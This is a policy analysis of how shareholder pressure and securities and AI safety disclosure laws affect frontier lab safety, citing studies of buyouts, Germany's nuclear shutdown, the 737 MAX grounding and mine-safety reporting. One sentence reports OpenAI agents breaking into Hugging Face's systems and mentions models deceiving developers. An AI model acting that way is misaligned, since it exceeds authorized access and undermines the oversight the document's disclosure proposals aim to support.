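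Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied 244 listed companies that private equity firms bought and took off the stock market between 1997 and 2007. After the buyouts, injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% compared with similar workplaces elsewhere. The fall was larger at companies that had probably faced more short-term pressure, such as those followed by many analysts and owned by shareholders who traded often, but Cohn and colleagues call any conclusion about this speculative.

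Buyouts usually add a lot of debt, which on the earlier evidence should have made these companies more dangerous. Injuries fell less where the new owners borrowed more, but other changes outweighed the debt's effect. Executives told the researchers that they had begun collecting more information and monitoring operations more closely. An attentive owner may therefore matter more for safety than whether a company is listed.

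The coal study and Liang and colleagues' study may differ because they involve different kinds of accident. Reporters and inspectors can spot a factory that injures 9 workers in 100 instead of 8, but a mine can ignore an unlikely danger for years without an accident to report. The dangers that most worry frontier labs are of this second kind, so ordinary scrutiny of listed companies probably protects the public from those dangers less well than it protects factory workers from injury. Scrutiny should work better for frequent AI failures, such as leaked data or bad advice to customers.

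### Germany's nuclear shutdown

The German government gave nuclear operators far less warning of a new rule than most industries get. In December 2010, it had extended the lives of the country's reactors by 12 years on average. The four operators had campaigned for the extension, and their heads had all signed a newspaper advertisement against an early exit from nuclear power. On March 14, 2011, three days after the earthquake that caused the Fukushima disaster in Japan, the government suspended the extension for three months and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down for safety checks.

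Betzer, Doumet and Rinne (2011), in *How Policy Changes Affect Shareholder Wealth*, measured abnormal returns over the 20 trading days after the earthquake.

| Companies | Average abnormal return | Change in market value |
|---|---|---|
| German nuclear and conventional power | −3.50% | −€2.1 billion |
| German renewable energy | +17.89% | +€1.9 billion |
| Nuclear power elsewhere in Europe | +0.71% | +€5.9 billion |

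The German industry as a whole lost very little, because renewable energy firms gained most of the value that the power companies lost. Investors evidently expected customers to need electricity from somewhere else. A halt at one AI lab should work the same way, since its customers would still want a model. The gain elsewhere in Europe is less reliable, because a 0.71% move over 20 days could easily be chance.

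Betzer and colleagues argue that investors had seen almost no chance of a German shutdown, so the fall in share prices should not understate its cost. However, Fukushima could have lowered the value of nuclear companies even if Germany had done nothing. The −3.50% average includes companies that burned coal or gas and could profit from higher electricity prices, so it probably understates the loss to the reactors' owners.

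The three-month moratorium soon led to a permanent shutdown when Parliament voted on June 30 to close every reactor by 2022. Investors who had treated the moratorium as a sign of stricter rules to come were right. Given this precedent, an AI lab's shareholders might also expect a temporary government halt to lead to lasting restrictions.

The operators complied with the shutdown, and three of them then sued the federal and state governments over the moratorium. One, RWE, claimed about €230 million from the state of Hesse for two reactors at Biblis. NERA, a consultancy that Hesse hired for its defense, argued that the shutdown had raised electricity prices and so increased profits at RWE's other power plants. The court agreed that these gains should count and proposed a settlement much closer to Hesse's figure than to RWE's.

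The operators agreed to drop the moratorium cases in December 2016 as part of a wider deal with the federal government that also covered the cost of nuclear waste. The dispute over the permanent phase-out lasted longer and brought them more money. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the four operators about €2.4 billion in compensation.

Shareholders' losses gave the companies a reason to sue, but the reactors stayed off in the meantime. If a lab sued over a halt, the court might also deduct the lab's earnings from its other models when setting compensation. The lab would have less reason than the reactor owners to wait ten years for that compensation, because a frontier model would be obsolete by then, while a reactor can still produce the same electricity.

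### The grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing resisted a halt more openly. After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, Boeing kept selling the aircraft and airlines kept flying it. The company's shares reached a record high at the start of March 2019. On March 10, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing another 157 people.

In the two trading days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, Boeing's shares fell about 11% while the S&P 500 rose nearly 2%, an abnormal return of roughly −13%. The shares rose slightly on March 13, when the United States grounded the aircraft. Most other countries had already grounded it by then, so investors had probably priced in the US decision. An event study of March 13 alone would therefore wrongly show no loss from the grounding, and a study of the whole week can't separate that loss from the damage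 the crash did to Boeing's reputation.

On March 12 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called President Trump to argue that the aircraft was safe. Boeing publicly supported the grounding a day later, when it was almost certain to happen. The aircraft did not return to service in the United States until late 2020. In 2022 the company successfully lobbied Congress to waive a deadline that would have required newer cockpit alerts on two later versions.

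A congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had contributed to the design failures of the Boeing 737 MAX. This fits the argument that rivalry makes companies hurry, but it's hard to say how much of the pressure came from investors, because Boeing would have wanted to match Airbus's new aircraft even if a single family had owned the company.

Accidents can also lead shareholders to push for caution. Boeing's investors sued its directors for failing to oversee safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle in 2021. The same year, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the US aviation regulator. In Cohn and Wardlaw's data, companies were worth 6.1% less for each standard-deviation increase in their injury rate. Careless companies may be badly run in other ways, so injuries may not explain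 all of that difference.

Losses like these would deter a lab less than they should deter an aircraft maker. Boeing's customers owned the grounded aircraft and demanded compensation, and investigators could trace both crashes to a particular design. The victims of an AI catastrophe might have no contract with the lab and no way to prove which model was responsible. Their losses could also far exceed the lab's value.

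A lab that halted while its competitors continued could also lose more customers than Boeing did. Airbus had a backlog of several years, so airlines tired of waiting for the 737 MAX could not quickly replace it. Claude's customers could switch to a competing model much sooner.

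## What AI labs must disclose, and to whom

Analysts, reporters and inspectors can press a frontier lab to be careful only if they know what it is doing. How much they can learn depends on securities law, which protects people who buy the lab's shares, and on newer laws in California, New York and the European Union, which try to protect the public from the most capable models.

### What a listed lab must tell investors

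Now that Anthropic is listed, it must publish an annual report with audited accounts and a shorter report after each of the first three quarters. The annual report must include up-to-date risk factors, and the quarterly reports must describe any material change in them. Under the usual deadlines, Anthropic's first annual report is due by the end of March 2027.

A publicly traded company usually has four business days to file a notice on Form 8-K after any event on a fixed list. The list includes signing a major contract outside ordinary business, losing a chief executive and suffering a material cyberattack. The theft of a model would probably qualify. The list does not include a dangerous test result or a decision to postpone a model.

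People who buy shares in an IPO can sue over a false or incomplete prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For most later statements, they have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. OpenAI is still private and doesn't file the reports required of public companies, but it would still break the law by deceiving investors who buy its shares.

A risk factor can mislead investors if it describes a danger as possible when it has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' personal data. Alphabet said in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, an appeals court let much of the case go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. A lab therefore has a legal reason to describe actual incidents in its filings, as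 Anthropic did in its prospectus.

### Whether a dangerous test result is material

Most of these duties cover only material facts, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks, the US Supreme Court said that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and the size of its effect on the company.

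Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion discovers that its next model could help someone build a biological weapon. The table lists three possible consequences and multiplies the probability of each by the loss it would cause.

| Possible consequence | Probability | Loss of value if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week delay for more tests | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2%, or $3bn |
| Three-month halt while rivals continue | 20% | 15.6% | 3.1%, or $47bn |
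| Accident that destroys the company | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1%, or $1.5bn |

The probabilities are invented. The first two losses are probably too high for a delay to one model, because they come from the earlier valuation examples, in which a delay postpones all of a lab's cash flow.

The law sets no percentage above which a fact becomes material, but a one-in-five chance of the three-month halt would very likely be material. The two-week delay might not be. The accident has the smallest expected loss of the three, although it could kill a great many people. A court might still consider it material because it would ruin the company, but under the test, deaths matter only through their effect on the company, such as lawsuits, lost customers and stricter rules.

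The lab's managers are also the first to estimate the probabilities. Anthropic has said that its tests did not clearly show whether models had crossed its danger thresholds. When results are that ambiguous, managers who want to avoid disclosure can honestly choose a low estimate, and shareholders would struggle to prove later that it was unreasonable.

### When a lab can stay silent

Companies do not always have to disclose material facts immediately. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), shareholders sued a company that stored a type of heavy fuel oil because it had not discussed a new international rule that would sharply limit the use of that fuel in shipping. The company's shares fell about 41% when it announced that customers were leaving. The Supreme Court ruled that the main antifraud rule lets investors sue over a half-truth, meaning a statement that misleads because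 it leaves something out, but not over pure silence.

A lab with a dangerous test result can therefore often say nothing until its next regular report. Meanwhile, it can't tell investors that the launch is on schedule if it knows the result may delay the launch. Executives who know about the result can't sell shares or tip off favored investors until it is public.

The lab also has to disclose a material result before it sells new shares. A lab that needs money therefore cannot stay silent when bad news would cost it most. This gives its managers a reason to avoid running, shortly before raising capital, a test that might produce a worrying result, or to raise the money before running it.

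Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, has a stricter rule. It requires companies to disclose material information promptly except in unusual circumstances, but lets them wait if early disclosure would harm their plans. Investors generally can't sue over a breach of this rule, so it is a weaker deterrent than the antifraud laws.

### Possible changes at the SEC

On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting listed companies file one half-yearly report in place of the three quarterly ones. According to Fenwick's *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* (2026), a company would choose once a year and could not switch mid-year. If it filed its annual report 90 days after the year's end and its other reports 45 days after each period, the longest wait between reports would grow from about four and a half months to seven and a half.

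By August 8, the SEC had received more than 170,000 original comment letters, and 99.5% of them opposed the plan, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The plan was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that a group of professors thought the proposal overstated the benefits and understated the harms. Anthropic has to report quarterly until the SEC adopts the plan.

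The SEC has no disclosure rule specifically for AI. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it and report its material effects. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, rejected the idea because he thinks existing rules already cover anything material, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). He is right that the rules already cover a serious danger to a lab's business, but without a common format, investors can't easily compare one lab's tests with another's.

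Enforcement of the existing rules may become stricter. On October 30, four days after Anthropic published its prospectus, the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, 2026). He did not name a company, and the concern at the time was an AI investment bubble, not safety. The agency's enforcement actions fell again, to 348, in the year to September, although WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the agency's leaders want staff to do more.

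Shareholders may lose another way to ask for information. Current rules let shareholders with fairly small stakes put a proposal to a vote, such as a request for a safety report. *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals* (Beyoud, 2026) reports that the SEC moved to scrap those rules in September. This would matter less at Anthropic than at most companies, because the founders could already outvote everyone else.

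### State and EU safety laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require labs to disclose safety information whether or not they are publicly traded. The EU's AI Act imposes similar duties for models that pose what it calls systemic risk.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
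| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Presumed above 10²⁵ |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
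| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The New York details come from Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the California fine comes from *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a voluntary EU code that sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

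Both state laws require labs with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, these labs must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A lab could therefore comply by accurately describing weak tests.

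A lab can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it can also weaken the framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Investors who disliked an expensive commitment could press the lab to remove it, although the lab would have to publish the revised framework.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may leave out important models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. If regulators count computing power the same way, neither state requires safety reports on those models. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high and should cover more of them.

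The definition of a serious incident is also narrow. In both states, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm generally counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems might not have met these criteria, but it might have qualified under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely.

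The dangerous test result in the earlier example would not count as an incident. If the lab released the model, it would have to publish a summary of the risk assessment. If it used the model only for its own research, it would send a summary to the state, normally every three months and in confidence. The public might never learn about the result, even though the lab was using the model to build a more powerful one.

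State officials can share these reports with other parts of government. California will start publishing anonymized summaries of incidents in 2027 and New York in 2028, so investors may learn that an incident occurred without learning which lab was responsible. A listed lab that reports an incident confidentially to a state still has duties to investors, so it must decide whether the incident is material.

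The state fines are tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If disclosing an incident lowered its value by just 0.1%, shareholders would lose $1.5 billion, or 500 times New York's highest fine. The EU's 3% fine is a more serious threat, since it would come to about $2 billion on a year of revenue at the same rate. Labs also have reasons to comply besides the fines, because a lab that hid an incident could face lawsuits and lose customers' trust.

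The EU requires more documentation, but UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* points out that the AI Act does not oblige labs to publish their safety and security protocols. The state laws may be less secure because President Trump has issued an executive order against state AI regulation, though UC Davis expects the order to have difficulty succeeding.

### The White House accord and the bills before Congress

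Legislators removed outside audits from California's bill, but a voluntary agreement now includes them. Companies signed that agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on September 29. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

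The companies therefore have to choose auditors a month before those standards are due. They will presumably also pay the auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in financial auditing, where a firm that is too strict may lose a client. Securities law could give the promise some force, because investors could sue a listed lab that falsely told them an independent auditor had approved its safety controls.

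DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants labs to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This would give the government a closer look at the self-improving AI that led Dario Amodei to call for a slowdown. Labs might resist because the information could also help rivals copy their methods.

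Three proposals in Congress would give the government much more access to labs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes them as follows:

| Proposal | Main provisions | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, and power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Not yet law |
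| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside labs, and liability for models' unintended actions | Discussion draft; most measures start after 18 months |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The information would go mainly to the government. The public would probably learn more from the regulator's decisions, such as a refusal to approve a model, than from the tests behind them.

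The SAFE AI Act could also lead labs to tell investors more. If a lab had to pay for harm its models caused to others, shareholders would bear more of the cost of that harm. The lab would then have to disclose a serious risk of such harm as a material fact, even without a new disclosure rule.

### Harm to shareholders and harm to everyone else

Large companies often say little about the risks of AI. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, comprising the top 100 and a random 100 from the next 900. They used a language model to find mentions of 24 kinds of AI risk, and people checked the results.

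Of the 100 largest companies, 32 did not acknowledge any of the risks. Thirteen of the 100 develop general-purpose AI models, and 11 of these acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two acknowledged misalignment. None of the 100 mentioned the danger that competition leads companies to release AI at the expense of safety, although experts ranked it among the five most severe risks and it is the one that pressure for growth would make worse.

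The study measures what companies disclose rather than how safe they are, since a company may manage a risk that it never mentions. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was listed when Saeri and colleagues collected the documents in early 2026. Anthropic's prospectus later covered several dangers that the largest companies hardly mentioned. The stricter liability for an IPO prospectus may explain some of the difference, but Anthropic had also been unusually outspoken about AI risks before it went public.

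Even a very frank prospectus is about harm to shareholders. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harm to everyone else. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, keeps a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed, including people wrongly flagged by a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and a Polish doctor whose skills declined after relying on AI. Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and does not mention the loss of skills.

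The statement would explain who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti argues that investors need this information too, because AI saves less money than it appears to if people have to spend hours checking it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report at least every two years on how it serves the people it affects. Chakravorti says its disclosures so far describe effort more than results.

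A lab has good reason not to write such a document voluntarily. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation," and a detailed list of harms would give opponents more to use. Many of the harms in the register also came from other companies' systems, so a lab could reasonably object to answering for them. A legal requirement would work better if every lab had to report on the same harms, but only for its own models.

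### Employees as a source of information

Employees may know about a danger long before it appears in any report. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Federal law separately protects people who report securities violations to the SEC, which can pay them a share of the penalties.

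These protections do not clearly cover an employee who talks to a private safety evaluator. That gap may matter in a dispute at OpenAI, which announced on October 9 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust." OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

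The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which tests AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what information the researchers shared and what their agreements allowed. A company can have a legitimate reason to protect confidential information, especially if it plans to go public, because traders could profit from learning a test result early. But evaluators can sign confidentiality agreements and promise not to trade, so this risk doesn't justify withholding dangerous results from them altogether.

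No public evidence links investors to the dismissals. But the dismissals, which came less than a month after Sam Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI, could still make the company's staff more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

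## Whether disclosure rules change how firms behave

Closing the gaps in these laws would achieve little if labs didn't change their behavior. Disclosure would weaken investor pressure only if it made a halt less costly to shareholders or carelessness more costly. There is some evidence from older industries on whether it can.

### How disclosure could reduce the cost of a halt

Suppose two labs would each be worth $1,000 billion if a disastrous accident were impossible. One has a 2% chance of an accident that would wipe out its value, and the other has a 10% chance. They are therefore worth $980 billion and $900 billion, but investors who can't tell which is safer value each at $940 billion. The safer lab would gain $40 billion in market value by proving that it is safer.

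If the riskier lab became as safe as the other without investors knowing, its share price would not change. If reliable safety reports showed the improvement, the lab's value would rise 8.9%, from $900 billion to $980 billion. That gain would exceed the 3.5% loss from a shared three-month halt in the earlier valuation example, but not the 15.6% loss from halting alone.

A lab could also announce in advance which test results would make it pause. Investors would then have less reason to read a pause as a sign of hidden trouble. But the shares would mostly just lose their value earlier, when investors begin to expect the pause. If the lab then skipped it, the shares would rise, so managers would still have a motive to break the rule unless the penalty were large.

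Disclosure may help more by letting labs check on each other, which Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators could also do. A lab that has to guess whether its rivals have stopped training may keep going because it fears the cost of stopping alone. If it could confirm that they had stopped, its expected cost would be close to that of a common halt.

### Why companies keep bad news to themselves

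Labs could publish all this voluntarily, and according to an old argument in economics, they would. Suppose a lab's safety tests show it what its shares are worth. Investors know that it has run the tests, but they know only that the value is equally likely to be anywhere between $70 and $100. If the lab publishes nothing, investors might first assume the average, $85. Any lab whose shares are worth more than that would publish, so the shares of the silent labs must be worth $77.50 on average. Labs with shares worth more than $77.50 would then publish too, and so on, until investors assumed that a silent lab's shares were worth only $70.

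Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained that managers may keep quiet anyway because investors often don't know whether a silent company is hiding bad news or has no news. If investors think there is a 75% chance that a lab has run the tests, labs whose results make them worth less than $80 stay silent. Investors value silent labs at $80 because half of them have not tested and are worth $85 on average, while the other half are hiding results that make them worth $75 on average.

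When all values are equally likely, the fraction of tested labs that hide their results is

√(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the chance that a lab has tested. The fraction is a third when *p* is 75% and a sixth when *p* is 96%. It reaches zero only when investors are certain that every lab has tested. A well-enforced duty to test would therefore make silence much harder to explain away. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, reached a related result: the more likely investors are to learn whether a company has the information, the less bad news it can withhold.

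Dye's 1985 argument concerns information that moves the share price without changing future earnings. Disclosing a dangerous test result could also lose a lab customers or help attackers find weaknesses, which gives the lab further reasons to stay silent.

Companies seem to hide their worst cyberattacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% after the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered the withheld ones. This fits Dye's argument that companies publish mild bad news and withhold severe bad news. Some of the difference could also come from investors punishing companies for the concealment.

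### Mine safety records in financial reports

The best evidence that disclosure can make companies safer comes from US mining. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the SEC to include injuries and safety citations in their annual and quarterly reports. They also had to file a Form 8-K whenever they received an imminent danger order, which signals an especially serious breach. The government's mine inspectorate already published these records on its website. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) therefore examines what happened when public information became easier for investors to find.

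Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes a study that compared mines whose owners had to file with the SEC with mines whose owners did not. Both groups faced the same safety law and the same inspectorate, so any general change in enforcement should have affected both. After the disclosure rule began, citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% at the mines with SEC-filing owners, relative to the others. The researchers measured citations per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections can't explain the fall in citations.

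The improvement came with a 0.9% fall in productivity relative to the comparison mines, much smaller than the 13.2% rise in output per hour that Gilje and Wittry found when mines came under listed ownership. Disclosure may therefore have reduced the danger from the pressure of listed ownership while preserving most of the financial gain.

Christensen and colleagues think that repeating the records in SEC filings mattered because investors read those filings and seldom look at the inspectorate's website. When a company reported an imminent danger order on Form 8-K, mutual funds reduced their holdings by more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the website. The median share price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse. Socially responsible investment funds reacted especially strongly.

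Other evidence on share prices is weaker. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, put the average loss after such a filing at 0.39%, though even that would cost the shareholders of a $1.5 trillion lab almost $6 billion. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found no market reaction to coal companies' periodic safety disclosures and only mixed evidence of a reaction to fatal accidents. These results can be compatible, since a periodic report adds up events that may be months old, while a Form 8-K reports one serious event within days. So a rule for labs would probably affect share prices more if it required prompt reports of particular incidents.

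Managers may also have improved safety because they did not want to put their names to a list of violations. If so, a similar rule could work at a lab whose founders have little to fear from shareholders.

It's less certain that the rule caused the whole improvement. Congress acted after an explosion at a listed company's coal mine killed 29 people in April 2010, and listed owners may have become more careful after that disaster even without the rule. They were also more likely than other owners to close dangerous mines after the rule began. Closing a mine protects its workers, but customers may then buy more coal from mines that the rule does not cover.

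Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, criticizes the rule for exempting owners that are not registered with the SEC. A similar rule for AI would apply to Anthropic immediately but would not cover OpenAI until it filed publicly for an IPO, which would give OpenAI another reason to delay filing. Disclosure rules can also shift investment to companies they don't cover. When the EU and Canada made oil, gas and mining companies disclose payments to foreign governments, those companies invested less, and companies from places without such rules made some of the investments instead.

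The mining rule's simplicity probably helped. Owners must report mine by mine and disclose an imminent danger order within four business days, even if inspectors later withdraw it, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. *Mine Safety Disclosures to the SEC* (2014), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, found that companies understood what they had to report and that the SEC had little to criticize.

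Disclosure seems to have had similar effects elsewhere. *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger, Sautner and colleagues, 2021) found that harmful environmental and social incidents became less likely after countries made companies report on those subjects. US factories cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 7.9% after they were required to publish them, apparently because managers could compare their own factories' emissions with those of others. Labs could make the same kind of comparison if they all published the results of the same tests.

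### The SEC's rule on cyberattacks

The duty to report material cyberattacks on Form 8-K took effect in December 2023. A hacked company is the first to judge whether the attack on it was material, as a lab would be with a dangerous test result, whereas a government inspector decides whether a mine has broken the rules.

In *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, Block (2025) examined 54 of these filings by 36 companies. From the day before the filing to five trading days after it, the companies' shares fell 3.07% on average. Shares of companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49%, while those of larger companies rose 0.43%. A lab of Anthropic's size might therefore expect little reaction to an ordinary incident.

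Block did not adjust these figures for overall market movements, and sorted companies by their value at the time of the study rather than before the attack. A company that had lost much of its value since the attack was therefore more likely to count as small, which could exaggerate the difference between small and large companies. Some companies also filed two or three times, possibly about the same attack.

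Investors learned very little from many filings. Debevoise's *Key Takeaways from a Year of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2025) describes a flurry of early reports stating that the attack had not materially affected the company. Companies described a material impact for fewer than 10% of disclosed incidents, according to IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025).

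In May 2024 the SEC clarified that companies should use the mandatory section of the disclosure form only for material cyberattacks. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) reports that of the 41 companies that disclosed attacks after April 2024, 26 used a voluntary section and 15 used the mandatory one. The mandatory filings became more detailed, so the clarification seems to have helped investors tell serious attacks from minor ones.

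The same rule requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. Haapamäki and Sihvonen (2026), in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, analyzed 3,440 of these descriptions and found that investors and financial analysts barely responded to them. Larger companies and those more exposed to cyber risk wrote different kinds of reports from the rest, but companies that had been attacked or had serious weaknesses in their systems did not. Investors could therefore learn little from the wording about which companies had these problems.

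Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggest two less discouraging explanations. Investors may already have learned the important facts from reports of particular attacks, and companies may write vaguely to avoid helping hackers. Experts told the researchers that the rule's main benefit was making companies document their own procedures. This could matter at AI labs too, because a manager who has to record who can stop a training run may find that no one can. But these studies measure what companies wrote and how investors reacted, so they can't show whether companies became harder to hack.

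### More frequent financial reports

More disclosure can also make companies more short-sighted. Between 1950 and 1970, US companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports, at different times depending on where their shares traded. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, found 545 cases in which the SEC or a stock exchange made a company report more often. They matched the company in each case with one of similar size in the same broad industry that already reported quarterly.

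When companies had to report more often, they cut capital spending by 1.8% to 1.9% of their assets relative to the matched companies. This was roughly a fifth of the average company's capital spending, which was 8.6% of its assets. A broader measure that includes acquisitions and sales of equipment fell by 1.5% of assets. The reductions lasted at least five years.

Companies' productivity and sales growth fell, whereas productivity should have risen if closer scrutiny had merely stopped managers from wasting money. The cuts came mainly in industries where investments take a long time to pay off, and short-term assets such as inventories did not fall similarly. Stein's model would predict these results, because quarterly reports give investors more chances to mistake a slow investment for a bad one.

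*Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism* describes an experiment in which frequent reporting made managers only modestly more short-sighted. When EU companies had to publish quarterly statements in words, mostly without sales or profit figures, their investment did not fall, though managers did more to hit quarterly profit targets. Quarterly profit figures therefore seem more likely than regular communication with investors to make managers short-sighted.

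Safety research is probably the long-term investment most at risk at a lab. Training a model is also a long-term investment, but it can bring in revenue within months. If quarterly results make managers favor whatever brings returns soonest, they might keep training models and cut safety research. Kraft and colleagues could not study research spending because the figures were missing for more than 80% of their observations.

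The SEC's plan for half-yearly reports could ease some of this pressure. A six-week halt to all sales would remove about 46% of a quarter's revenue but only 23% of a half-year's. The loss would be the same but look less alarming in the accounts. A regulator could let labs report their profits less often while still requiring them to report dangerous incidents promptly.

### Whether to run a dangerous test

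A badly designed rule could lead labs to learn less about their own models. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a new model with a 20% chance of a dangerous flaw. If the lab releases a flawed model without testing it, there is a 5% chance of an accident that destroys the company. Skipping the test therefore costs shareholders an average of $10 billion (20% × 5% × $1 trillion).

The test costs almost nothing, but fixing a flaw would delay the model and cost $25 billion. If the lab can keep the result private, testing has a 20% chance of leading to that cost, or an expected cost of $5 billion, so the lab runs the test.

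Suppose the lab has to publish a bad result immediately, and the publicity costs it another $75 billion in lost customers and new restrictions. Testing then costs the lab $20 billion on average, so it does better by not testing.

| Rule | Average cost of testing | Average cost of skipping the test | The lab's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to publish | $5bn | $10bn | Tests and fixes flaws privately |
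| Must publish a bad result at once | $20bn | $10bn | Skips the test |
| Must publish at once and must test | $20bn | $10bn plus the expected penalty | Tests if the expected penalty exceeds $10bn |
| Must publish after fixing the flaw | $8bn | $10bn | Tests |

Requiring the lab to publish without requiring it to test is worse here than having no rule, because it leaves the public with a 1% chance of an accident that the lab would otherwise have prevented. But if a flawed model had more than a 10% chance of destroying the company, the lab would test even if it had to publish at once.

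A duty to test solves the problem only if skipping the test is expensive. If regulators catch half of the labs that skip it, the penalty has to exceed $20 billion, about ten times the EU's maximum fine for a lab with Anthropic's revenue. A simpler rule would forbid a lab to release a new model or use it internally until it has filed the test result. The law would also have to specify the test, or labs could meet the duty with an easy one.

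### Delays, formats and auditors

In the last row of the table, a lab may fix the flaw before publishing the result, which reduces the cost of publicity from $75 billion to $15 billion. Testing then costs an average of $8 billion (20% × $40 billion), and the lab tests even without a legal duty. Delaying publication also keeps attackers from learning about a flaw before the lab fixes it.

The cyber rule already allows something similar when immediate publication would endanger national security or public safety. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers claimed to have copied its customers' call records. It reported the theft to investors 12 weeks later, after the Justice Department approved a delay.

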